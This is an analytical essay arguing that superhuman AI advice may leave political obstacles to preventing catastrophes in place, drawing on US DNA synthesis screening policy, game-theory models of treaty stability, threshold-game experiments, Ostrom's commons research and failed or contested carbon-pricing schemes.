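# Why superhuman AI advice may not remove the political obstacles to preventing catastrophes

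## What the claim is and what it takes to prevent a catastrophe

Governments know of many measures that would lower the risk of nuclear war, pandemics and climate damage, and they could afford a good number of those they have not adopted. Often they fail to adopt a measure because some party would lose by it, the rules let someone block it, or the parties do not trust each other to keep a bargain. These are political obstacles, which better knowledge alone would not remove. Artificial intelligence is now overtaking human experts in one field after another, and some people expect it to remove these obstacles as well as solve scientific problems. The more pessimistic claim examined here is that an AI could advise better than any human expert and still leave much of the gap between known remedies and real protection.

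Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a useful case because people who disagree about much else support it. Laboratories order DNA online by submitting a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. This speeds up vaccine work and basic research, but it also gives an attacker a way to order parts of a dangerous virus. Before shipping, a company that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer is legitimate. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter to US legislators printed in a biotechnology magazine, argues that screening should be compulsory. The signatories rank it among the best understood and least disruptive measures in biosecurity. Sixty-nine leaders in AI and national security signed the letter, according to the newsletter of a US commission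 on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026). They included the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI, who set aside a fierce commercial rivalry to sign, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

Federal rules on screening synthetic DNA orders still do not cover laboratories, companies and individuals that use private money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the stronger policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Violators can lose their funding at once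 and stay ineligible for up to five years. Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress address the gap for privately funded buyers, but Congress has not passed them. On 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and other organisations were still urging lawmakers to pass one, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act.

### From a known remedy to protection

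Preventing a catastrophe requires five steps. Someone has to discover a remedy, and the parties who matter have to agree that they want it. A body with authority then has to adopt it, agencies and firms have to carry it out, and later governments have to keep it.

DNA screening has a long record at each step. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus made the danger clear. Private developers had written screening software by the mid-2000s, so discovery took only a few years. The more responsible synthesis companies agreed soon afterwards, forming a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Adoption took until 2023, when an executive order made screening a condition of federal research money.

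The government then failed to keep the rules it had adopted. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a US government web page, describes the detailed rules of April 2024 below a notice that agencies will revise or replace them, in line with a new president's order of May 2025. The replacement, the November 2026 policy, came 15 months after the order's deadline. It doesn't take full effect until October 2027, NIST's part depends on available funding, and a future administration can revise the policy again.

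Most of the quarter-century after 2002 was therefore spent on the steps that follow discovery. Not all of that time was political delay, because the new policy is better designed than the old one and its details had to be developed. NIST will test suppliers and their software, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, will have to refuse any job that verified software has not authorised. An able adviser might have worked out these details sooner.

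Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds a similar mix of difficulties. Keeping the rules up to date as the technology changes is largely a matter of analysis, and AI could help with it. Gridlock in Congress and the risk of regulatory capture, in which firms come to steer the agency that regulates them, are political problems. NTI points out that the text of a law to close the gap already exists, so drafting is not the bottleneck. Sponsors would still have to merge the two bills, but an AI could do that in minutes once they had decided what they wanted.

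### Four basic terms

Economists and political scientists have names for the situations that recur at these steps, and an apartment building supplies an example of each.

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A lamp in a shared stairwell is an example. In a collective action problem, each party does best by not contributing, although all would be better off if everyone contributed. For example, every resident of a building wants a clean stairwell, but each would rather a neighbour swept it.

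A distributional conflict is a dispute over who gains and who loses, and it can persist even when everyone agrees on the facts. For example, all the owners in a building may accept an engineer's report that the lift needs replacing, but the owner on the ground floor may still refuse to pay a share. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change existing policy. When a couple own a flat jointly, each is a veto player over its sale because both must sign.

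DNA screening involves all of these. Safety from an engineered pandemic is a public good. A supplier that screens bears the cost alone and, according to the preamble to the new federal policy, competes against firms that skip the safeguards. A universal rule would impose new costs on suppliers that serve only private customers and have so far screened nobody, but it would benefit the whole population. To become law, a bill must pass the House and the Senate and normally needs the president's consent.

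Advice can sometimes change what people take their interests to be, and the argument has to allow for that. A second engineer's report, however good, will not make the ground-floor owner use the lift. But if it found that the lift shaft was undermining the foundations, the owner would have a reason to pay.

### What counts as AI advice

AI advice means analysis, forecasts, drafts, negotiating help or arguments that an AI gives to people who keep the power to decide.

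An AI can provide analysis, which includes research, forecasts and policy design, such as an estimate of how many dangerous orders a screening rule would catch. It can also invent cheaper technology, such as a way to screen an order or generate electricity at a fraction of today's cost. This still counts as advice because people choose whether to build it. An AI can help with deals by finding trades the parties have missed or by drafting terms for a stalled text, such as the unfinished annex to the international pandemic agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes hypothetical AI delegates that would negotiate with full knowledge of each side's secrets, output only the agreed deal and forget everything else. Finally, an AI can use persuasion to try to change the beliefs and wishes of the people who decide, or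 of the voters they answer to.

An AI that itself ran an agency or enforced a treaty would hold power, and its effects would not depend on whether anyone followed its advice.

At the end of 2026, the best AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. According to the letter in GEN, they also outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedure in the virologists' own specialities. AI advice is therefore already superhuman in some subjects, but skill at proofs or virology is weak evidence of skill at legislation or diplomacy.

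### The argument in premises

With these terms the claim becomes a short argument:

1. For some catastrophic risks, people already know a measure that would lower the risk at an affordable cost. (Empirical.)
2. Governments fail to adopt or keep the measure because of interests, rules or a lack of trust, and not because they lack knowledge. (Empirical.)
3. Advice, however good, does not by itself change those interests, rules or levels of trust. (Partly a matter of definition, partly empirical.)
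4. So the gap between the known remedy and actual protection may remain after superhuman advice arrives. (Conclusion.)

Risks differ in whether an affordable remedy exists and in why governments have not used it. Screening is fairly affordable, but it is an incomplete remedy. The letter's signatories want suppliers to keep records of orders partly because some threats will evade the initial check, including sequences that look harmless one at a time. The cause of the delay is harder to establish. A bill that has stalled for lack of attention looks much like one that somebody is blocking, and good advice would help the neglected bill more.

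The argument depends most on the premise about advice. Advice by definition doesn't change who holds formal power, but it is an open empirical question whether it can change interests and trust. A cheap enough technology can turn a loser into a winner, and a clever negotiator may find a trade that satisfies a party who would otherwise refuse. But the way leaders treat the advice they can already get is some evidence for pessimism, because it suggests that a shortage of good advice is not what holds them back. Officials could get better advice today by listening to impartial experts, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity.

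The premises show only that superhuman AI advice may fail to remove the political obstacles, not that it will. They don't establish how much of the gap would remain, or for which risks.

### Why not leave it to superintelligence?

Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think that this inquiry is irrelevant. In their view, everything depends on alignment, the task of making an AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend for it. If alignment fails, humanity loses control of its future, and a better screening law will not matter. If it succeeds, people can use the aligned superintelligence to solve their other problems. Either way, they conclude, effort spent now on pandemic or nuclear policy is wasted.

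*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rejects this "all or nothing" view but grants that it is often right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, then spending money today to search for drug candidates by hand achieves little. The paper also forecasts changes in politics. New technology might let rivals make binding promises that they cannot make now, or verify a treaty without exposing their secrets, and rapid growth might leave people richer and more willing to pay for safety. A defender of the view can add that humans are poor judges of what a superintelligence could not find, so a conflict may look insoluble today only because we cannot imagine the solution.

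The paper's answer is mainly about timing. Some dangers may arrive before any AI that can manage them. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that by much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting it all, but once one of them wins the race, it will no longer have a reason to share.

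Researchers who compare charitable causes also ask defenders of the view to explain how AI would solve problems that human intelligence has not solved. They propose a rough test of whether a problem is "AI-solvable", based on how many separate things have to go right, whether AI is good at each of them, and whether AI will also help the people working against a solution.

The number of steps matters because their chances of success multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps from discovering a remedy to keeping it had an independent 80% chance of success. All five would then succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An AI that made discovery certain would raise that to 41%, and making agreement certain too would raise it to 51%. Real steps are not independent, however. A remedy that costs almost nothing is easier to agree on, adopt and keep, so this arithmetic understates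 what a breakthrough can do.

The researchers were most confident that AI would help with innovation. They also expected it to help with economic hurdles, but were much less sure it would help with cultural and political change. They point to HIV, where excellent drugs exist but political decisions in the United States have taken away money and infrastructure for delivering them.

Malaria and factory farming differ on the question about opponents. No industry would use AI to protect profits from malaria, whereas meat companies can use AI to defend their business as readily as campaigners can use it to attack them. DNA screening faces more dangerous opponents, since an attacker could use AI to design sequences that evade the software. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test the software for this weakness.

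The answers to such a test are judgements, and they can change when challenged. On factory farming, the researchers first argued that even if AI invented very cheap cultured meat, building the plants would take years. A critic replied that AI-designed processes and abundant investment could make construction quick. One of the researchers conceded the point and relied instead on the social and legal barriers that might keep people from switching, while allowing that a large enough price difference could change habits fast. The remaining dispute was over how far low prices can overcome custom and law.

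Other critics objected that the reply addresses the wrong claim, because work on AI may matter enough to outweigh other work even if AI leaves the value of that other work intact. A milder version holds that AI cuts the expected value of other projects by 50 to 90%. The researchers answered that they had disputed only the claim that other work becomes useless, and that AI can also make such work more valuable. For example, controls on the ingredients of biological weapons achieve little while few people know how to make a weapon, but much more once AI has spread the knowledge. The objection is serious for donors choosing between causes and for people choosing careers, but it doesn't affect whether a supplier with only private customers will screen its next order, which depends on that supplier and on Congress.

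## Free riding between countries

Congress can require every supplier of synthetic DNA in the United States to screen its orders, but it has no such power over suppliers abroad. A government that requires screening protects people everywhere, because a pandemic that began with one unscreened order would cross borders. Yet its own firms and customers bear the whole cost. Each government is therefore tempted to rely on other countries' screening without requiring its own, which economists call free riding.

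A state can deal with free riding within its borders by taxing everyone or passing a law. No central authority can do this for the world, as Ostrom (2009), in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, observed of energy use. Governments can sign treaties, but they are free to stay out, and no third party can enforce a treaty on those that join. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that a treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. Free riding between countries would remain a problem even if every country were united at home, though some political scientists think that conflict within countries does more to hold back climate policy.

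### How large a treaty can be

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how many members a self-enforcing treaty can have.

Suppose 100 identical countries each decide whether to make one unit of effort. The unit costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. If all 100 act, each gains 96.5 (100 − 3.5). But whatever the others do, each country is better off by 2.5 (3.5 − 1) if it doesn't act.

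Now suppose some of the countries form a treaty. The members choose whatever is best for them as a group, and Barrett assumes that they keep their word. Outsiders do nothing. With three members, acting would cost each of them 3.5 and bring each a benefit of 3, so they would not act. With four members, each would have a net gain of 0.5 from acting. None of the four wants to leave, because the remaining three would then stop acting and the leaver would get nothing.

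If a treaty has five members, each gains 1.5. But if one leaves, the other four still find it worthwhile to continue, so the country that left gains 4 without contributing. Members of any larger treaty also gain more by leaving. In a 50-country treaty, for example, a member gains 46.5 by staying and 49 by leaving. Only the treaty of four is stable. It gives the world a total gain of 386, which is 4% of the 9,650 that full cooperation would bring, and each outsider gains eight times as much as a member.

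A cheaper remedy can make the outcome worse. Suppose an AI finds a way to cut the cost from 3.5 to 1.5. The effort is now worthwhile with only two members, and a third would gain 1.5 by staying but 2 by leaving. The stable treaty therefore shrinks to two, and the world's total gain falls by about half. A country has less to lose by leaving because the lower cost lets a smaller group carry on without it. Each country acts on its own only when the cost falls below 1, the benefit it gets from its own effort.

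| Cost of one unit | Countries that act | Total gain | Gain if all 100 acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5 | 100, by treaty | 50 | 50 |
| 3.5 | 4, by treaty | 386 | 9,650 |
| 1.5 | 2, by treaty | 197 | 9,850 |
| 0.9 | 100, without a treaty | 9,910 | 9,910 |

At a cost of 99.5, every country joins because the treaty collapses if even one stays out, but they gain hardly anything from it. Barrett concluded that nearly universal treaties can sustain themselves only when the gains from cooperation are small.

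Real countries differ, and each can do a little rather than all or nothing. A large country may also benefit enough to act alone. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, noted that the consensus on small treaties came from particular worked examples. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) used more general assumptions and found that large treaties become stable once cutting emissions is cheap enough, although by then countries could get the same benefits by acting independently. The drop from four members to two may therefore be peculiar to the simple model, but the finding that treaties add little when countries most need them has held up better.

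Every country in this example knows the costs and benefits exactly, and a perfect adviser who served only one of them would tell it to stay out of a treaty that already had four members. Barrett drew the same lesson for the climate talks at Kyoto in 1997. He argued that skilled negotiators, leadership and an active community of experts would not be enough unless the payoffs also made it credible that members would punish a free rider. The Kyoto Protocol had no mechanism to deter countries from staying out.

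### What a known threshold changes

In the treaty model, each unit of effort does the same amount of good. Some dangers have a threshold instead. A fishery can collapse once the stock falls below a critical size, and an ice sheet may start an unstoppable retreat at some level of warming. Near a threshold, one country's effort can determine whether everyone suffers a disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the effect on 400 students in Germany, playing in groups of ten for real money. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither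 was binding.

Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150 chips. Others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after they had bought their chips. The experimenters also varied whether players knew the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20 in the uncertain version. Ten groups played each version.

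| What the players knew | Average chips in the pool | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the disaster, and the other four had at most a 20% chance of escaping it and did not escape. At least three quarters of the players in these groups gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% of players in the groups that knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged. Two of the groups that knew the threshold still failed to avoid the disaster, each with a single player who gave far less than pledged.

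The difference comes from what a player gains or loses by buying one chip fewer. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who buys 14 saves €1 and loses more than €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group is safe only when everyone buys 20. A player who then buys 19 saves €1, gives up €0.05 of benefit and raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15. The player comes out €0.80 ahead on average. But if everyone drops the expensive chips for this reason, the pool falls to 100 and disaster is certain.

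When the players know the threshold, they face a coordination problem in which each benefits from contributing as long as the others contribute too. They need only reassure one another, which they can do by talking. As Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. This is the best evidence that analysis alone can sometimes defeat free riding, because the players cooperated once they knew the threshold, without being paid or forced to. Whether they knew how bad the disaster would be did not significantly affect cooperation. If governments behave the same way, research that locates a threshold would help cooperation more than better estimates of the damage.

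### Whether real thresholds can be known that well

Knowing the threshold roughly is not enough. In the same game, a player will keep buying the last chip only if the uncertainty spans less than about 16 chips, because a wider range makes each chip too unlikely to matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested one range narrower than this and one wider. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten guaranteed that they would avoid disaster, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the threshold lay between 140 and 160, every group failed to avoid disaster.

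In practice a government would start out uncertain and learn more as the danger approached. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed money over ten rounds. Some groups knew from the start that they needed to raise $120. The rest knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

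A warning that put the threshold within 30% of $120 made no difference. A warning that put it within 10% raised contributions. Groups that got this warning had an average 61% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that got no warning and 90% for groups that knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups in each condition, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. Even with the more precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 that would have made them safe, which was just $2 more per player than an equal share of $120.

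Knowledge of the climate is much vaguer. One well-known estimate puts the danger point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the atmosphere has already passed the lower figure. Barrett and Dannenberg thought this kind of uncertainty was largely irreducible. With AI, that may turn out to be too pessimistic, since better models could extract more information from the same measurements. But the surest way to locate a tipping point is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to avoid crossing it. For fish stocks, or for the debris that could make an orbit unusable, AI might narrow the range while there is still time to act. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics don't seem to have a comparable threshold, such as a number of warheads or unscreened orders at which safety turns into certain disaster.

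The precision required also depends on the stakes. The limit of 16 chips comes from dividing the €15 loss by the €0.95 that a player saves on the last chip. If the loss were €95, the limit would be 100 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would become a coordination problem. So climate negotiators might need less precision than the students did if the damage is large enough compared with the cost of avoiding it. An AI that made the most expensive emission cuts cheaper would help in the same way.

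Countries can also design a treaty to create a threshold. The MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships set technical standards for oil tankers that became more worthwhile for each country to adopt as others adopted them. Restrictions on trade with non-members, which the ozone treaty used, can have a similar effect. An able adviser could look for more such designs, but governments would still have to be willing to impose the restrictions.

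### Repeated play

Governments deal with one another year after year, so a country that free rides today may be worse off for it later. Game theorists have shown that this can support cooperation among any number of players who care enough about the future. If they all threaten to stop contributing for good once anyone cheats, a cheater loses more than it gains.

Barrett objected that a large group would not carry out the threat. He considered a milder rule, under which the others stop contributing until the cheat has made amends by contributing alone. In the example of 100 countries with a cost of 3.5, each of the others gets 1 from the cheat's contribution during the punishment, but 96.5 if they forgive the cheat and resume at once. They will therefore forgive, and the cheat knows it. In a group of four, punishing brings each of the others 1 and forgiving only 0.5, so the threat is credible.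 In a group of five, forgiving brings 1.5, so the threat is not credible. The limit is four countries, the same as in the model without repetition.

The best reply changes the punishment so that it doesn't hurt the punishers. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) proposes that when a country falls short, its obligation for the next period should rise and everyone else's should fall by the same total. Suppose three gardeners each owe 10 kilos of carrots to a shared harvest, and one delivers only 7. The next year she might owe 14 and the others 8 each. The total stays at 30, so the group loses nothing by punishing her and the other two have no reason to let her off. Once she has delivered, everyone goes back to 10. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that fell short had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the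 next period, while the others' obligations stayed the same. That pushes the total above the best level and gives everybody a reason to renegotiate.

Heitzig and colleagues proved that no country or group of countries could gain by abandoning their rule, however many countries took part. The proof assumes that everyone can see what each country has contributed, that a market equalises the cost of further cuts, and that the countries have already agreed on the total and on each one's share. A country that never accepts a share has no obligation that the rule could increase, so the rule doesn't solve the problem of getting countries to join.

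This rule was published in 2011, yet under the 2015 Paris Agreement governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. An AI adviser could plausibly invent rules as clever as this one, but better rules would help most where countries have already agreed how much each should do.

### Ostrom's reply from the commons

Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, questioned the standard theory, which assumes that people decide separately, without communicating, and predicts that they won't cooperate unless an outside authority imposes rules. She and two colleagues reviewed case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments on shared natural resources. They found plenty of free riding, but also many groups that had made their own rules and kept to them, particularly where people trusted one another to reciprocate. The threshold experiments fit this finding.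 If their members had acted out of self-interest, groups facing an uncertain threshold would have bought no chips, but they bought nearly 80, which was still too few to prevent the disaster.

The groups Ostrom studied were small or medium-sized, and she acknowledged elsewhere that the global commons are harder to manage. Barrett added that these groups operate inside states. The fishing cooperative at Alanya in Turkey, one of her best-known examples, made its own rules, but national legislation had already given it authority over the matters they covered.

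Ostrom recommended acting on climate change at many levels at once instead of waiting for a global treaty. Many measures that cut emissions also bring local benefits. A household that insulates its home saves on heating, whatever other countries do. She cited an estimate that better insulation and more efficient cars could cut families' emissions by about 30%.

Milinski and Marotzke (2022), in *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*, tested the idea with German students in groups of nine. Each group had to collect €180 over ten rounds, and if it failed, the players had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Groups that played as a single unit collected only about the target amount on average. Other groups played as three teams, and each player could earn up to €8 extra if their team reached or came close to €60. These groups collected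 significantly more than they needed. In another version, the teams could fine one another, which they did almost once a round, but the fines did not increase contributions.

The successful groups were split up and paid, while the single units were neither. The payment, which offset up to €8 of a €20 contribution, might alone explain much of the groups' success. That supports Ostrom's point about local benefits more than her point about trust, and it agrees with Barrett's model, in which countries act once their own benefit covers the cost. AI advice could be valuable here, because cities and households often don't know which measures would pay for themselves. But it wouldn't get countries to take measures that cost them more than they gain.

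### Would AI advisers cooperate more readily?

Governments might free ride less if their advisers were inclined to cooperate. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models in a threshold game much like the students'. Four of the five contributed roughly a fair share whenever there was any risk of disaster. Four also contributed when there was no risk and contributing could only reduce their own payoff. With no risk, most gave less when told that only their own payoff mattered. A government would presumably tell its adviser to put the national interest first, which might override the adviser's default tendency to cooperate.

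More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models built to reason at length before answering free rode considerably more than ordinary ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in every setting, and when the agents acted as personal assistants, the single agent fulfilled a given request about twice as often. Rival governments could in principle consult one shared adviser, but each could still ignore the adviser's plan.

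These are small games, and Huynh and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models rather than the strongest available. Still, the results fit the argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) that cooperation depends on how several parties respond to one another, and that one party cannot bring it about by being smarter.

### All, one or the weakest

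The treaty model fits problems in which every country's efforts add up, such as cutting emissions. Any country can leave the work to others. Advice helps most if it lowers the cost of acting below what each country gains for itself, or if it locates a threshold precisely.

Other problems need only one success. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, one country can deflect it for everybody. NASA tested the method in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, and it didn't need a treaty. Inventing a vaccine is similar. A large country may gain enough to pay the whole cost, and if it hesitates, a cheaper design may be enough to persuade it. AI advice is likely to help most with these problems, because it supplies the missing knowledge and few parties have to agree. Countries may still wait for one another to pay, or quarrel over who gets the vaccine first.

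Eradicating a disease depends on the country where control is weakest. Smallpox threatened every country until the last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977, and only then could the world safely stop vaccinating. Free riding is less tempting here because once all the other countries have succeeded, the outcome depends on the last one's effort, and the others have good reason to pay for it. Advice is most useful for finding where the disease persists and where money would do the most good. But effective polio vaccines have existed since the 1950s, and the wild virus persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan long after most countries had eliminated it. Vaccinators there needed safe access to children and the trust of their parents.

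DNA screening across borders also depends on the least careful supplier, since an attacker can order from whichever one doesn't check. A rich country could give away good screening software, and AI could make it cheap to run, so cost would no longer be an excuse. But a supplier whose customers prefer not to answer questions would still have a reason to refuse the software, and only its own government could require it to screen.

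## Concentrated losers and scattered beneficiaries in carbon pricing

Whether a government will make its own firms pay for everyone's safety depends partly on who would lose at home and how hard they would fight. Suppose a measure would cost ten firms $100 million each and bring 100 million people $20 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, a net gain of $1 billion. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such a measure can still fail.

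A firm that spends $5 million on lobbying breaks even if it lowers the measure's chance of passing by five percentage points. A citizen who gives $5 to the campaign for the measure breaks even only if the gift raises that chance by 25 points, which no gift of that size could do. For most people, learning what is in the measure isn't even worth an evening.

The firms also have a free-riding problem, since each would like the other nine to pay the lobbyists. But ten firms can meet in one room and see who hasn't paid, which a hundred million people can't do, and each firm has enough at stake to act alone if it must. Olson thought that large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as the legal help a trade union provides.

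### What a carbon price does

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. A government can set the price as a tax, or it can cap total emissions, issue permits up to that limit and let firms trade them, so that the market sets the price.

Economists like carbon pricing because the regulator doesn't need to know where emissions are cheapest to cut. Suppose one factory can cut its emissions for €20 a tonne and another for €80. A rule requiring each to cut one tonne would cost €100. With a carbon price of €50 a tonne, the first factory would cut two tonnes for €40, and the second would keep emitting and pay the charge. Emissions would fall by the same amount for less than half the cost, and the government can return the revenue to the public.

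If a government divides the revenue from a carbon tax equally among all adults, most people get back more than they pay, because the rich burn more fuel than the poor and so pay more of the tax. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) mentions 3,354 American economists who publicly backed a tax of this kind. Few policies have had such strong expert support, so a lack of advice is unlikely to explain why so many governments have dropped or avoided this one.

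### Prices that voters and governments rejected

Voters in Washington State rejected two different carbon-pricing measures. The 2016 measure would have taxed carbon dioxide at $25 a tonne from its second year and used most of the money to cut the state's sales tax. Several environmental groups and unions withheld their support because they wanted the money spent on clean energy and poorer districts, and 59% of voters said no. The 2018 measure would have spent the money much as those groups had asked. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million against it, roughly twice what its supporters spent, and 57% of voters said no. Olson would have expected the oil companies' campaign, but the money may not have decided the result, since opponents spent far less in 2016 and won by slightly more.

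In July 2012, Australia began charging several hundred large emitters A$23 a tonne for their carbon emissions. The government cut income tax and raised benefits to compensate households, and it gave free permits to industries that competed with foreign firms. But the prime minister, Julia Gillard, had promised before the previous election that there would be no carbon tax. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned on abolishing the carbon price, won the 2013 election and repealed it in July 2014. His government kept the tax cuts that had already taken effect.

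France raised its carbon tax from €7 a tonne in 2014 to €44.60 in 2018 and planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. Most of the extra revenue went into the general budget, which left many households worse off. In November 2018 a petition against fuel prices drew enormous support. Hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests began blocking roundabouts and toll booths, and the government froze the tax.

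In 2019 Canada introduced a carbon charge on consumers' fuel in provinces without an adequate scheme of their own, and it returned the money to households. The charge started at C$20 a tonne of emissions and reached C$80 in 2024. About 80% of households got back more than they paid, according to *Do dividends make carbon taxes more popular?*, an article in the clean-energy newsletter Volts. The Conservative opposition still made "axe the tax" its slogan. In March 2025 the new prime minister, Mark Carney, reduced the charge to zero, although his own Liberal Party had introduced it.

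The angriest opponents in France and Canada were drivers, not ten firms with $100 million each at stake. Drivers were as scattered as the beneficiaries, and in Canada many of them were beneficiaries. Olson's arithmetic therefore explains only part of this record. It leaves out that people notice a price on a filling station's sign more easily than a payment into their bank account, and that politicians can organise scattered people when doing so could win votes.

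### Two prices still in dispute

The European Union agreed in 2023 to create a second carbon market, ETS2, which will cover fuel for road transport and heating. Fuel suppliers will buy the permits and pass the cost on to drivers and households. Governments have already delayed its start from 2027 to 2028. The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026) describes how ministers softened it further in October 2026. If the price rises above €45 a tonne (in 2020 prices), the EU can release 40 million extra permits to bring it down, twice as many as before.

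The leaders of Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic asked in November for ETS2 to be delayed until 2030, according to Euronews' *Visegrad Group leaders demand ETS2 delay to 2030* (2026). Eight other governments, including Germany's and Spain's, wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to oppose any further change. In the letter, quoted in Ekolist.cz's *Osm zemí EU odmítá další odklad systému povolenek ETS2, ukazuje dopis* (2026), they argue that ETS2 would reduce Europe's dependence on imported fuel. Higher prices since the closure of the Strait of Hormuz early in the year had added €127 billion to the import bill. The Commission is now updating its assessment of how ETS2 would affect households and firms, and ETS2 is still officially due to start in 2028.

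The dispute over charging ships for their emissions is between states. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft under which ships would pay for emissions above a set limit. This would have been the first global charge on greenhouse gas emissions, about 3% of which come from shipping. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported it. In October 2025 governments voted for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year (ABC News, *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*, 2026).

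The IMO met again in the first week of December 2026 but did not vote. Delegates instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from January 2030, according to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026).

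The outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emission targets with one, which will split in two later, and leaves the new targets blank. A shipowner who missed the target could invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. That idea came from a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq.

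Rising seas threaten the existence of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, so its people have more at stake than those of any oil exporter. The island states organised early and fought hard, first for a flat levy on all shipping emissions and then for the compromise, so scattered beneficiaries were not the difficulty here. Olson's theory explains who will fight, but a strong motive was not enough to win, because the United States could make threats and the island states could not.

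### Whether correct information helps

If people oppose a carbon price because they wrongly expect to lose, an AI could tell each of them the truth. Douenne and Fabre tried something close to this in February and March 2019, during the yellow vest protests. They described a carbon tax of €50 a tonne to a representative sample of 3,002 people in France. The tax would add €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol, and every adult would get €110 a year back. They estimated from household budget data that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would. Only 10% approved of the policy, and 70% disapproved.

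They then gave some respondents a personal estimate based on their home, heating and driving, and told them that such estimates were right in five cases out of six. Among those who would gain but had expected to lose, only 12% came to accept that they would gain. People gave more weight to an estimate that they would lose than to one that they would gain. This bias was strongest among opponents of the tax, and stronger among highly educated people than among others.

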